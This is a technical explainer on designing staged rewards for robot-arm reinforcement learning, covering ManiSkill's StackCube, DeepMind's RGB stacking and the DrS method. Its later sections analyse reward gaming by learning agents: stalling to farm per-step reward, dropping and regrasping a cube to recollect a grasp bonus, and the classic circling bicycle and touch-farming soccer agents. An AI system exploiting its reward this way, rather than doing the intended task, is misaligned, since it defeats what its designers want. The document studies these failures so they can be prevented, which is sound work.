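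The researchers also tested an earlier method that uses the current stage's terms and adds a fixed maximum reward for each completed stage. The robot never completed the pick-and-place task with this method. On a simpler task, reaching four points in order, it was stuck at the third for about 3,000 rounds of learning. The researchers attribute this to the rewards for completed stages being so large that the small initial reward for the fourth point had little effect. When they cut the rewards for completed stages to the minimum instead, the robot never got past the first point, because moving on meant giving up a reward it already had.

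None of these comparisons includes a sum with fixed weights, so they don't show how much the changing weights improve on a well-tuned sum. The method adds only two settings, K and μ_min, but the designer still has to choose the 12 maximum weights in the table, a process the researchers describe as tedious.

### When a sum is enough

A sum with fixed weights works well for short tasks whose terms rise together. SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for the simulator on which ManiSkill runs, adds a reaching reward and a lifting reward with no gates. The episode ends with a bonus of 100 when the cube has risen 2 cm. The gripper has to stay at the cube to lift it, so neither term needs to fall for the other to rise.

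The same is true of carrying a cube to a point in the air. *GS-Playground* (2026), which presents a simulator for training robots from images, gives a weight of 5 to both bringing the gripper to the cube and bringing the cube to its target, and gates the target term on the gripper having reached the cube. Equal weights are enough because the gripper stays at the cube all the way to the target.

Designers can check for this before training by computing every term along one successful attempt, such as a recorded demonstration, and looking for any that fall. With the terms in the two-cube table, terms fall at two points during stacking, when the robot lowers the cube and when it opens its fingers. Larger weights on later terms can make up for both drops, but the designer has to recalculate them whenever a term changes. The next section includes an experiment that compares a summed reward with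 stage-specific rewards.

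## Paying only for the highest stage reached

Under a highest-stage reward, a robot isn't penalized for lowering the red cube onto the green one, because the reward no longer contains a lift term. Designers write such rewards in three ways, which differ in how they pick the stage and keep later stages worth more than earlier ones.

### Three formulas

The maximum form computes a term for every stage and pays the largest:

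$$R(s) = \max_k\, r_k(s)$$

Using the largest stage term as the reward removes the need to decide separately which stage the robot is in. The reward for lifting an object out of a box, described earlier, works this way. The block-stacking and pick-and-place tasks in robosuite also take a maximum when the user switches on shaped rewards. *robosuite* (Zhu, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes the stacking task as placing one of two cubes on the other. In the pick-and-place task, the arm moves four objects from a bin into four containers.

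With several objects, a maximum over the stages isn't enough. Once the first object is in its container, its term is the largest available, so reaching for the second adds nothing. Counting the delivered objects fixes this:

$$R(s) = n(s) + \max_k\, r_k(s)$$

Here n is the number of objects already delivered, and the maximum covers only the remaining objects. If every stage term stays below 1, delivering an object always earns more reward than handling it did.

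In the overwriting form, the program works through the stages in order, and each later stage whose indicator is true replaces the value computed so far. ManiSkill uses this form for StackCube, its version of the two-cube task:

$$R = \begin{cases} 2\,(1 - \tanh 5d_g) & \text{by default} \\ 4 + (1 - \tanh 5d_t) & \text{if the fingers hold the red cube} \\ 6 + (u + q)/2 & \text{if the red cube is on the green one} \\ 8 & \text{at success} \end{cases}$$

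The lowest line that applies sets the reward. Here d_g is the distance from the gripper to the red cube, and d_t is the distance from the red cube to the point 4 cm above the centre of the green one, both in metres. The release term u is the opening between the fingers as a fraction of its maximum, and it becomes 1 when the grasp ends. The stillness term q is 1 − tanh(10v + ω), where v and ω are the red cube's linear and angular speeds.

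The offset form pays the current stage's term plus a fixed amount for each lower stage:

$$R(s) = \frac{(k - 1) + r_k(s)}{K}$$

Every term runs from 0 to 1, so each of the K stages covers an equal share of the range. DeepMind's RGB stacking task, from *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, uses this form with five stages and the 0.1 activation threshold described earlier. The robot has 20 seconds to stack a red object on a blue one, with a green object in the way.

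| Stage | What raises its term | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach and grasp | Gripper nearing the red object, then fingers closing on it | 0 to 0.2 |
| Lift | Height of the held object, from 5.5 to 10 cm | 0.22 to 0.4 |
| Hover | Red object nearing a point 4 cm above the blue one | 0.42 to 0.6 |
| Stack | Nothing: the term is 1 within 3 cm sideways and 1 cm in height | 0.8 |
| Leave | Gripper nearing a point 10 cm above the stacked object | 0.82 to 1 |

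The term for closing the fingers counts only when the gripper is within about 2.3 cm of the object. Within that range, closing the fingers without gripping anything raises the reward to at most 0.15. The reward reaches 0.2 only when the grasp sensor triggers.

### The ordering condition

All three forms need the same property. Write m_k for the lowest reward the robot can get in stage k and M_k for the highest. For every stage,

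$$m_{k+1} > M_k$$

Suppose the robot has done everything that stage k rewards and collects that stage's highest reward, M_k, per step. Its next action takes it into stage k + 1, where it may start at the worst point and collect the lowest reward, m_{k+1}. If m_{k+1} is less than M_k, the reward falls when the robot makes progress, and if the two are equal, progress doesn't increase it. Requiring m_{k+1} > M_k prevents both problems wherever the robot crosses between the stages. This is stricter than necessary when the robot can only cross at certain points, but the designer doesn't have to work out which ones.

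To meet the condition in the overwriting form, the designer needs b_{k+1} > b_k + w_k, where b_k is the constant that stage k starts from and w_k is the most its term can add. The offset form spaces the stages automatically, but if a term could begin at zero, the worst reward in one stage would equal the best in the stage below. The 0.1 threshold in RGB stacking prevents this tie, because a stage can't take over until its term contributes at least 0.1/5, or 0.02.

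In StackCube, the lowest reward in each stage is higher than the highest reward in the stage before it. Reaching for the cube gives at most 2, and holding it gives at least 4. Carrying it gives at most 5, and a cube on the target gives between 6 and 7. The final stage gives 8. The environment can divide all these values by 8 to keep the reward at or below 1, which doesn't change their order.

The order also fixes the conflict in the sum, where lowering the cube into place reduced the reward. In StackCube, the reward is 4.71 when the red cube is directly over the green one and 10 cm above its starting height, and about 6.75 when the red cube is held still in place. However, lifting by itself barely changes the reward. If the cubes start 20 cm apart, the reward is 4.23 with the red cube held on the table and 4.22 with it held 10 cm up. The robot increases its reward mainly by moving the cube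 sideways towards its target.

### How a violation shows up

Suppose a designer finds that the robot is slow to approach the cube and raises the maximum reaching reward in StackCube from 2 to 4.5. This breaks the ordering condition, since the reward can be as low as 4 while the robot holds the cube. The effect depends on the form of the reward. The table assumes that the centres of the gripper and cube coincide during a grasp.

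| Situation | Reaching pays up to 2 | Up to 4.5, overwriting | Up to 4.5, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper 2 cm from the red cube | 1.80 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| Gripper at the cube, fingers open | 2.00 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Holding the cube, 20 cm from the target | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.50 |
| Holding it, 15 cm from the target | 4.36 | 4.36 | 4.50 |
| Holding it, 5 cm from the target | 4.76 | 4.76 | 4.76 |
| Holding it in place on the green cube | 6.75 | 6.75 | 6.75 |

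With overwriting, the reward drops by 0.26 when the robot grasps the cube, so an agent that has just learned to reach gets more reward by keeping its fingers open. With the maximum, the reward stays at 4.50 from the moment the gripper reaches the cube until the cube is 11 cm from its target, because the reaching term is still the largest. Over that distance, the agent gets no extra reward for carrying the cube closer. If the reaching term could go up to 5, the reward would stay flat until the cube was set down.

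A plateau of this kind is easy to miss because the reward never drops. The designer can see it by plotting the reward along one successful attempt, where the curve stays flat while the robot is visibly making progress. Training logs are weaker evidence. When the condition holds, no state in StackCube has a reward between 2 and 4, so a per-step reward of 1.9 means reaching and 4.7 means carrying. An average is harder to interpret, since 3.3 could come from an agent that carries the cube in half of its attempts and only reaches it in the rest.

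Hand-written code sometimes corrects for this problem. Mu and colleagues reprint the ManiSkill reward for opening a cabinet door, which is mostly a sum of terms with stage constants. One term gives up to 1.5 for swinging the door quickly and switches off when the door is open enough. At that point the stage constant rises by 2, and the code adds another 1.5 to compensate for the lost term, with a comment giving smooth transition between stages as the reason. The code also starts to penalise movement. For a door turning at 0.5 radians per second and moving at 0.2 metres per second, the penalty is 0.45, so the reward rises by about 1.55 when the door crosses the threshold. Without the added 1.5, it would rise by only 0.05.

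A reward can meet the condition and still have flat stretches. In RGB stacking, the reward is 0.8 when the object is in the right place, whether or not the fingers still hold it, and it changes again only when the gripper is about 6 cm above the object. The agent has to discover without guidance that it should let go and move up, although completing the manoeuvre adds at least 0.02 per step.

### A later stage can hide an earlier one

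The ordering condition concerns the size of the rewards and assumes that each stage's test passes at the right time. If a later stage's test passes too early, its reward term replaces the one still needed to guide the robot.

This can happen in RGB stacking because the hover term, as the paper's appendix defines it, depends only on the distance between the red object and the point above the blue one, and doesn't require a grasp or a lift. The term exceeds 0.1 when the red object is within about 16.7 cm of that point. The basket floor is only 25 cm across, so two objects lying on it will often be close enough. If they lie 10 cm apart, the hover term is about 0.32 and the reward is 0.46 before the robot has moved. Approaching or grasping the red object then adds nothing, since those stages give at most 0.2. The reward rises only when the red object moves closer to its target. The episode that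 the paper plots starts in the reaching stage, so its objects presumably lay further apart.

Adding a condition that the robot is holding the object would restore the earlier guidance. Without that condition, an agent can also skip the earlier work and still collect a later stage's reward, a problem covered in a later section.

The reward nevertheless trained capable agents. Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021), in *rgb stacking*, released five policies, one for each set of test objects, trained in a slightly different version of the simulator. The policies observe exact object positions and succeed in 75.6% of attempts on average, from 47.4% on the hardest set to 89.5% on the easiest. In the paper's own simulator, a hand-programmed controller averaged 45% on the same object sets, and people steering the arm with game pads averaged about 47%. On the released policies' hardest set, the robot often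 has to use the red object to tip over the blue one before it can stack. None of the five stages rewards that step, but the hand-programmed controller also did poorly on this set, so the missing stage may not be the cause of the low success rate. These comparisons show that the task is difficult and that the agents learned it, but none of them tests this reward against another form.

### Learning the stage terms from data

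The condition can also hold by construction when a program learns the stage terms. DrS, the 2024 method of Mu and colleagues, starts from the semi-sparse reward and fills in the guidance within each stage:

$$R(s') = k + \alpha \tanh\big(D_k(s')\big), \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Here k is the stage of the next state s′, counting from 0. D_k is a discriminator, a small neural network trained to tell two kinds of attempt apart. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the reward in stage k lies between k − α and k + α. The ordering condition becomes

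$$(k + 1) - \alpha > k + \alpha \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With α = 1/3, the reward ranges from −0.33 to 0.33 in stage 0, from 0.67 to 1.33 in stage 1, and so on, with a gap of at least 0.33 between neighbouring stages. The limit on α is 1/2 rather than 1 because the term it scales can be negative.

Earlier methods trained a discriminator to separate the agent's attempts from an expert's. As the agent improves, its attempts look more like the expert's, until the discriminator scores both about the same. The agent may have learned the task by then, but the reward is useless for training another agent. DrS instead trains its discriminator to separate successes from failures. That difference doesn't shrink as the agent improves, because the program stores old attempts and keeps training on them.

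With several stages, DrS labels each attempt by the highest stage it reached at any time. For D_k, attempts that got beyond stage k are positive examples, and the rest are negative. Suppose the robot grasps an object, carries it halfway and drops it, so that its highest stage is 1. Every state in the attempt, including those after the drop where nothing useful happens, becomes a positive example for D_0 and a negative one for D_1 and D_2. So DrS uses both meanings of "highest stage". The label depends on the highest stage reached during the attempt, while the k in the reward is the stage of the current state.

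Labelling whole attempts is crude, but it gives useful guidance because the discriminator sees many of them. If it trains on equal numbers of positive and negative examples and learns perfectly, its output is

$$D_k(s) = \ln \frac{p_{+}(s)}{p_{-}(s)}$$

where p₊ and p₋ are how often the state s appears in positive and negative examples. A state that appears equally often in both scores 0 and pays exactly k. A state three times as common in attempts that got further scores ln 3, and tanh(ln 3) is 0.8, so it pays k + 0.27. States that usually come just before a grasp therefore pay more than states from which the robot rarely gets there, even if both are equally far from the object.

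In each training cycle, the agent makes some attempts, and the program puts each one in a store for the stage it reached. The discriminators train on samples from these stores, and the agent then trains on past states, with rewards recomputed from the latest discriminators. Expert demonstrations are optional and go into the store for successful attempts. The program stops training a discriminator once enough attempts get past its stage, which saves computation and, according to the researchers, makes the reward more robust. When this phase ends, the reward can be used to train new agents from scratch on other objects.

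### How a later indicator switches on the earlier ones

The indicators for the door-opening task test whether the robot has grasped the handle and whether the door is open enough. The last indicator is the simulator's own success test, which also requires the door to be still. The task needs an extra rule because the robot may let go of the handle to finish, which makes the grasp test false even though the robot has completed that stage.

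The published code therefore sets an earlier indicator to true whenever the next one is true. Once the door is open, the handle counts as grasped even if the robot has let go, so the number of true indicators doesn't fall. Taking the largest k whose indicator is true would have the same effect without changing any of them.

The code makes one pass from the earliest indicator to the latest, which is enough for its two indicators. If there were three and only the last was true, the pass would turn on the second but not the first, which it had already checked. A designer who copies the rule for a longer task should loop from the latest indicator to the earliest.

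The rule also assumes that the later test can pass only if the earlier work is done or no longer matters. The researchers left out cabinets with a single door because a robot can open those by kicking the side of the door.

### Three task families

Mu and colleagues tested DrS on three families of ManiSkill tasks. Tasks in a family share a goal but use different objects, and the test objects were not used in learning the reward.

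| Family | Stage tests before success | Objects for learning the reward | Objects for testing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-place | Both fingers press on the object; object within 2.5 cm of its goal | 74 | about 1,600 |
| Turn faucet | Handle turning faster than 0.01 radians per second | 10 | 50 |
| Open cabinet door | Both fingers press on the handle; door past 90% of its range | 4 | 6 |

Success in pick-and-place also requires the arm and the object to be nearly still, and success in the faucet task requires the handle to pass 90% of its range. The faucet task's only intermediate test depends on the handle's speed, so the stage falls back to 0 if the handle stops before it reaches the target. This rewards the agent for keeping the handle moving, which suits a task where stopping halfway is no use.

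In all three families, new agents learned faster and did better with the DrS reward than with the semi-sparse reward, which had limited success within the training budget. Two other methods of learning a reward, one that recognises only success states and one that learns from recordings without practice, never succeeded. In pick-and-place and faucet turning, DrS did about as well as ManiSkill's hand-written rewards, but the researchers don't claim this for the cabinet doors. They ran each condition five times with different random seeds.

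The hand-written reward for cabinet doors took over a month to develop and has more than 20 adjustable numbers in over 100 lines of code. The stage tests take seven lines and one adjustable number. This comparison leaves out some of the work DrS requires, because DrS first has to train an agent to learn the reward. The experiments also used 100 to 200 demonstrations per family, which came from an agent that had already learned the task. DrS can work without demonstrations, but the main results don't measure how well.

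### What happens when the design changes

The researchers varied the design on the pick-and-place family only, training new agents each time on the test objects.

With two stages instead of three, agents still learned, but more slowly. Keeping a separate stage for coming to rest worked slightly better than keeping one for approaching the object, which suggests that stopping is hard to learn without its own stage. With a single stage, the learned reward failed to train new agents, even though the agent trained alongside it did about as well as with three stages. A reward can be good enough for the agent trained alongside it and still not guide a new one, which must learn the early steps from scratch.

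The exact boundary between stages mattered much less. The researchers loosened the test for an object being at its goal from 2.5 cm to 5 cm and 10 cm, and agents learned about as fast with all three. The success test stayed the same, and success still earned the highest reward. A looser threshold only switches earlier to the next discriminator, which then guides the object over the remaining distance. A hand-written reward would tolerate this less well, because a term that expects the object to be in place would start too soon. The researchers didn't loosen the grasp test, where errors are more serious.

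They also compared the DrS formula with a sum of all the discriminators:

$$R(s') = \sum_k \tanh\big(D_k(s')\big)$$

Agents trained on this reward did much worse. The sum has no stage numbers to keep the stages in order. Suppose the gripper is at the object and the three terms are 0.9, 0 and 0, which total 0.9. If the robot then grasps the object awkwardly, the terms become 0.9, −0.5 and −0.3, and the total falls by 0.8 to 0.1. With the DrS formula, the same step raises the reward from 0.30 to 0.83.

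This is direct but narrow evidence for using only the current stage's term. The summed version differs from DrS both in adding the terms of all stages and in dropping the stage number, and a sum that kept the stage number might have done better. The terms also came from discriminators and had equal weights, so the result is weak evidence about a hand-written sum with carefully tuned weights.

Three further experiments tested other parts of the method:

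- The researchers trained the older kind of discriminator, which separates the agent from the expert, and added its score to the semi-sparse reward. They tried several weightings, but new agents failed to learn from the result. Stage numbers alone don't rescue a poor within-stage term.
- Learning the reward also produces a trained policy, and they tried continuing to train that policy on the new objects. The DrS reward gave the best results, slightly ahead of the hand-written one. The semi-sparse reward gave very uneven results from run to run, even with this head start.
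- Giving the discriminators a 3D point cloud of the scene as well as the simulator's measurements made little difference to how well agents learned. The stage number still came from the simulator.

### Work since 2021 and 2024

RGB stacking dates from 2021 and DrS from 2024, and both forms remain in use. In ManiSkill's two-arm stacking task (*Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.two_robot_stack_cube*), the reaching stage averages one term for each arm, so it gives its full reward only when both arms are in position.

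Later evidence also shows that the ordering condition alone is not enough. The earlier method that failed in the 2025 study of box-carrying robots used a reward close to the offset form, which meets the condition or at worst ties. The offset form has the same weakness with many stages, because the first gains in a new stage are small next to the rewards for completed stages. In RGB stacking, the first sign of hovering adds as little as 0.02 to a reward of 0.4.

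DrS does not include a method for choosing the stages. Its researchers reported that ChatGPT proposed nearly the same stages they had chosen by intuition, and they suggested having language models write code that tests for each stage. Others now learn the stages from images. Examples are the 2026 work on expert videos mentioned at the start and *Stage-Aware Reward Modeling for Robot Manipulation*, a project page on a model that scores each video frame by its progress through the task.

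## Why an agent stalls before the last stage

StackCube's reward meets the ordering condition, yet an agent can still learn to hold the red cube on the green one until time runs out. Success gives a reward of 8, compared with 6.75 per step for holding the cube still, but letting go loses this advantage if success ends the episode, if the agent gives up a grasping reward by letting go, or if the cube falls too often.

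### When success ends the episode

Suppose the episode stops at success and no reward follows. An agent that lets go collects 8 once. An agent that holds on collects 6.75 at every step, which adds up to 6.75/(1 − γ), or about 34 at γ = 0.8 and 675 at γ = 0.99. A one-time bonus B is worth taking only if

$$B > \frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

where r is the most the agent can earn per step by waiting. A designer who raises γ from 0.8 to 0.99 therefore needs a bonus twenty times as large.

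If the episode runs on after success, letting go pays 8 at every later step, and it beats holding at any γ.

ManiSkill's training set-up lies between these two cases. According to ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.vector.wrappers.gymnasium*, an episode stops at success by default, but the ignore_terminations option makes it run to the time limit. *ManiSkill3* (2024), which presents the current version of the simulator, kept early stopping on in all its experiments with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common learning algorithm) because it saves simulation time. By the arithmetic above, a StackCube agent trained this way should keep holding the cube instead of releasing it.

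It has no such incentive if the learning target leaves out the usual cut-off. Tao (2024), in *RL Robotics Speedrun*, published a PPO script for ManiSkill tasks that stops episodes at success and uses γ = 0.8. Whenever an episode ends, whether through success or a time-out, the script adds the estimated value of the last state:

$$y = r + \gamma\,V(s')$$

This is the Gymnasium target without the factor that sets future value to zero at a true final state. The agent therefore learns as if the success reward would continue, even though the simulator has already started a new attempt.

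| What happens at success | Let go, γ = 0.8 | Hold, γ = 0.8 | Let go, γ = 0.99 | Hold, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends, no future value | 8 | 34 | 8 | 675 |
| Episode ends, estimated value added | up to 40 | 34 | up to 800 | 675 |
| Episode runs on | 40 | 34 | 800 | 675 |

The middle row includes "up to" because the script never trains the value estimate on a successful state. The simulator resets as soon as the agent succeeds, so the network has to extrapolate from similar states. If it gives the finished stack the same value as a held cube, then at γ = 0.8 letting go is worth 8 + 0.8 × 33.75 = 35, against 33.75 for holding. At γ = 0.99, letting go is worth 676.25 and holding 675, a difference of 0.2% that small errors in the estimate could easily hide.

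The low discount factor remains common. *Video2STL* (2026) trained StackCube agents for 30 million steps with ManiSkill's standard PPO code and γ = 0.8. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used values from 0.8 to 0.99, depending on the task.

A designer who moves a ManiSkill reward to another training library has to check how that library computes the target. RLinf supports both rules, and its documentation page *Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) Algorithm* describes the setting that chooses between them. "Standard" adds the future value only at time-outs, and "always" adds it at successes too. If the setting is "standard" and episodes stop at success, the first row of the table applies, and StackCube's success reward of 8 is far too small.

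### Making the bonus larger than waiting

Gudimella, Story and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation with Concept Networks*, let success end the episode and sized the bonus to match. They trained a simulated arm to grasp a block and stack it on a cube, with a separate policy for each part of the task. The reward for lifting was

$$R = \left(1 - \frac{t}{t_{max}}\right) \times \begin{cases} b & \text{if the block is above the target height} \\ w_p + w_h r_h & \text{if the fingers have closed on the block} \\ w_p r_p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

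Here t is the current step and t_max is the time limit of 50 steps. The term r_p rises as the fingers close, r_h rises as the block goes up, and w_p and w_h are their weights. The researchers set the bonus b higher than the total reward the agent could earn by staying in the best unfinished state for the rest of the episode.

They don't give b as a number, but the running example shows the scale. Without the time factor or discounting, 50 steps of holding at 6.75 would earn 337.5, so the bonus would have to exceed that. The time factor lowers the requirement because it shrinks the later payments. With n steps left, the bonus has to satisfy

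$$b > r\,\frac{n+1}{2}$$

which is at most 25.5r, or about 172. The factor also makes delay expensive, since waiting ten steps forfeits a fifth of the original bonus. Its drawback is that the lifting policy doesn't observe the time, so identical-looking states pay different amounts.

The finished system stacked the block in all 500 test episodes. The researchers didn't train a version with a smaller bonus, so the result doesn't show how much the bonus contributed. The stacking policy also never had to release the block, because the program kept the fingers closed throughout and the task ended when the block touched the cube in the right position.

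A reward function can also combine a small per-step reward with a large one-time bonus. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026) gives 0.5 for each step a hand holds an object in the target pose, and a single bonus of 45 when the object has stayed there for 20 steps in a row. If the episode ended then, the bonus would exceed the discounted total of the lost 0.5 per step for any γ below about 0.989, ignoring the reward's other terms.

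Subtracting a constant from every reward is an alternative to a large bonus. If StackCube's reward were 8 lower at every step, holding would give −1.25 per step and success would give 0, so the agent would have a reason to finish. But it would also have a reason to end the episode by failing. Gudimella and colleagues ended a stacking attempt when the block touched the ground. Under that rule, an agent stuck at the reaching stage would receive −6 or less per step if it carried on, and could avoid those penalties by dropping the block.

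### Letting go of the cube

A reward for grasping can keep the fingers closed even in an episode that continues after success. In the summed reward for the two cubes, with equal weights on the earlier stages, holding the red cube in place gives 3.40 per step, of which 1 comes from the grasp term. Without a release term, opening the fingers lowers the reward to 2.40 per step, and at γ = 0.8 this lasting loss adds up to 5. The agent therefore gets a higher return by holding the cube than by finishing the stack.

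A release weight of 1.1 would make letting go give more reward than holding, but by only 0.1 per step, compared with 4 at that sum's weight of 5. The reach term also rewards staying close to the finished stack, because it falls from 1 to 0.54 when the gripper backs 10 cm away.

ManiSkill avoids the conflict in StackCube by replacing the grasp reward with the opening and stillness terms once the red cube is on the green one. The fingers are about half open when they grip a 4 cm cube, so the opening term is 0.5. The term jumps to 1 when the grasp ends, so the robot doesn't have to open its fingers any further to get the term's full value.

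The jump matters because the fingers can barely open while they still grip the cube, so the opening term gives little guidance before release. On release, the reward rises by 0.25, or to 8 if the cube is also still. If letting go sets the cube moving, the stillness term falls, offsetting part of the gain. Releasing still gives at least as much reward as holding if the cube slides at less than about 5.5 cm per second and doesn't rotate.

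Some designers instead change the sign of the contact reward between stages. In *DASH*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2021) built a simulated child that picks up objects with a five-fingered hand and places or stacks them. A motion planner moves the arm between locations, and separate policies handle grasping and placing. Both policies' rewards include a count of the finger segments touching the object, with thumb segments counting five times as much as those of the other fingers. The count has a weight of +2 in the grasping reward and −0.5 in the placing reward. A grip that touches the object with one segment each of the thumb and two fingers has a count of 7, which adds 14 per step to the grasping reward and subtracts 3.5 per step from the placing reward.

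The placing reward has two other terms that favour letting go. One gives up to 10 per step for using little force. The other gives a bonus of 5 for each step in which the object is close to its final pose, with a further 20 if the hand has released it there.

Using its own camera-based estimates, the system completed 82 of 100 placing tasks and 70 of 100 stacking tasks. Some of the failures came from the motion planner. Jiang and colleagues didn't test a placing reward with a positive contact weight. A policy they trained only to reach and grasp succeeded, but one they trained to reach, grasp and stack failed. They don't say whether the conflict over contact caused the failure.

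In a single policy, a designer can get the same change of sign by gating the contact term on the placement test. The test then has to be reliable, because a false positive would reward the robot for dropping the object early.

### When the cube might fall

An agent may also hold on because letting go is a gamble. Suppose a successful release pays 8 per step from then on, and a fall leaves the agent with 2 per step, the most it can get for reaching. If the release works with probability p, it beats holding when

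$$8p + 2(1-p) > 6.75$$

which requires p to be more than about 79%. The discount factor cancels out, because all three payments continue forever.

That figure applies only if the agent never picks up a fallen cube. Picking the cube up again lowers the threshold by an amount that depends on γ. The table gives the success rate needed under three assumptions about what follows a fall.

| After a fall | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.99 |
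|---|---|---|
| The agent stays at 2 per step | 79% | 79% |
| It earns 2 for 15 steps, then holds the cube in place again | 79% | 35% |
| The episode ends | 84% | 84% |

With γ = 0.8, rewards 15 steps away count for so little that being able to recover from a fall hardly affects the agent's choice. A higher γ makes the agent more willing to risk a fall, but it also raises the bonus needed to make finishing worthwhile when success ends the episode.

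Whether releasing is worth the risk depends on the agent's current skill, not the skill it could reach with practice. An agent that stacks successfully in 30% of its releases expects a reward of 3.8 per step from letting go, so it learns to hold on and gets less practice at releasing. Its success rate may then stay at 30%, although practice could have raised it well above 79%.

StackCube's 3.3 cm sideways tolerance makes early releases risky, because a red cube near the limit topples when the fingers open. The green cube's top covers only about 46% of the area within the tolerance, so if the red cube arrived at random points in that area, fewer than half of the releases would work. Once the red cube counts as in place, the reward no longer includes a distance term, so that stage doesn't reward the agent for moving the cube closer to the middle. A tighter sideways tolerance would keep the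 distance term on for longer.

Raising the success reward is the other direct remedy. If the reward is 11.5 instead of 8, a release is worth trying once its success rate reaches 50%. Designers can also give the agent more practice at releasing. Jiang and colleagues started every placing episode with the object already in the hand, in one of 10,000 grasps collected from the trained grasping policy, so the agent could practise letting go without first learning to grasp.

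Waiting is sometimes the right thing to do. The trained placing policy in DASH sometimes dropped an upright object from just above the surface, and sometimes set it down before letting go. If an object was about to fall over, the hand often kept touching it to steady it. A reward that penalized every delay would discourage this kind of waiting.

### What a stall looks like in training logs

A stalled agent has a high return but a low success rate. ManiSkill's *Setup*, a guide to preparing its tasks for reinforcement learning, lists both among the standard measurements. These include success_once, which records whether the task succeeded at any point in the episode, and success_at_end, which records whether it succeeded at the final step.

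An agent that stalls can earn a higher return than one that succeeds. For example, suppose two agents both need 20 steps to bring the red cube into place and earn 60 on the way. One then holds the cube there for the remaining 30 steps, while the other succeeds on the next step.

| Measurement | Holds the cube | Lets go |
|---|---|---|
| Return in training, if success ends the episode | 262.5 | 68 |
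| Average reward per step in training | 5.25 | 3.24 |
| Return over the full 50 steps | 262.5 | 300 |
| Success rate | 0% | 100% |

During training, the stalled agent has a higher return and average reward than the successful agent, because the successful agent's episodes stop early. ManiSkill's evaluation guidelines require episodes to continue after success, which puts the successful agent ahead. The stalled agent still earns 87.5% as much, so a designer who looks only at the return could think its policy is nearly finished.

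The share of time an agent spends in each stage shows where it is stuck. In StackCube, a designer can count the steps with a reward between 6 and 7. The stalled agent in the example spends 30 of its 50 steps in that range and none at a reward of 8. An agent that is still learning spreads its time over several stages, and the shares change from one evaluation to the next.

The designer can't tell from these numbers why the agent stalls, but can test for the cause by taking states in which the agent holds the cube and running a short script that opens the fingers. If the reward falls even when the cube stays in place, the grasp reward is the problem. If the cube falls in more than about 21% of the trials, the risk is high enough to explain the stall when recovery is unlikely or γ is low. If neither happens, the designer can check whether the training code sets the future value to zero at success.

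## Collecting the same bonus again by dropping and regrasping

An agent stalls in one stage because it keeps earning reward there. If it receives the grasp reward only at the moment of grasping, it earns nothing more by staying in that stage and may earn more by dropping the cube and picking it up again.

This is a reward cycle: a loop of states that pays a net positive reward each time round without finishing the task. For a loop of n steps with rewards r₀ to r₍ₙ₋₁₎, the condition is

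$$L = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t r_t > 0$$

An agent that repeats the loop forever collects L/(1 − γⁿ), and the loop is harmful when that total exceeds the value of finishing the task. Standing still in a stage that gives reward at every step is a one-step loop, so stalling is a special case of the same problem.

If a loop contains both gains and losses, L depends on where in the loop the count starts, because discounting shrinks later terms. For dropping and regrasping, the count should start when the cube is in the fingers, since that is when the agent chooses whether to let go.

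### Entry bonuses and occupancy payments

The agent receives an entry bonus each time the task enters a stage, and an occupancy reward at every step the task remains there.

Suppose the robot gets an entry bonus of 1 for each new grasp, and needs ten steps to open its fingers, let the cube fall and grasp it again. With γ = 0.99, the grasps are worth

$$1 + \gamma^{10} + \gamma^{20} + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^{10}} \approx 10.5$$

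Suppose also that finishing the stack ends the episode and gives a single bonus of 5. An agent that grasps the cube once and finishes 20 steps later collects about 5.1, less than half as much.

A shorter loop would give an even higher total. If the robot only had to part its fingers by a millimetre to switch the grasp test off, it could complete a loop in two steps, and the total would be about 50.

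Lowering γ reduces the value of the loop but also reduces the value of a distant completion bonus. With γ = 0.8, the ten-step loop is worth 1.12, while grasping once and finishing 20 steps later is worth 1.06. Finishing is worth more than looping only if the agent can finish within 16 steps of the grasp.

A time limit doesn't reliably help either. In a 50-step episode, an agent that first grasps the cube at step 5 has time for five grasps, which earn a total of 5 before discounting, less than the 6 it would get by grasping once and finishing. But the correct learning target adds the estimated future value at a time-out, so the agent learns as if the loop went on forever.

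An occupancy reward, given at every step the robot holds the cube, removes the reason to let go. If the reward is 1 per step and γ = 0.99, holding on forever is worth 100, while holding for only five steps of every ten is worth about 51. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* gives a reward of this kind at each step the gripper holds the handle. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* rewards grasp quality at each step, meaning how well the grasp resists forces and torques. The term is 1 − ℓ², where ℓ is the fraction of its starting quality that the grasp has lost. It is 1 while the grasp is at least as good as it was at the start of the episode and 0.75 when half the quality is gone, so loosening and retightening the grip can't earn more than keeping it.

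The drawback is a stronger incentive to stall, since the robot gets only 5 for finishing but 100 for holding on. A reward function can also combine a per-step reward for holding with a bonus for entering the grasp stage. If holding gives 1 per step and the robot needs five steps without the cube to regrasp it, the robot collects more reward by dropping the cube once the entry bonus exceeds about 5.2.

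### Bicycles, soccer and robot arms

In the best-known case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle while steering it towards a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

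Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a short line of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step in the right direction gives an extra 3. One step forward and one step back then give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

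*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a soccer player that is rewarded for contact with the ball and learns to touch it and back away repeatedly instead of trying to win. This resembles the cube example, with touching in place of grasping.

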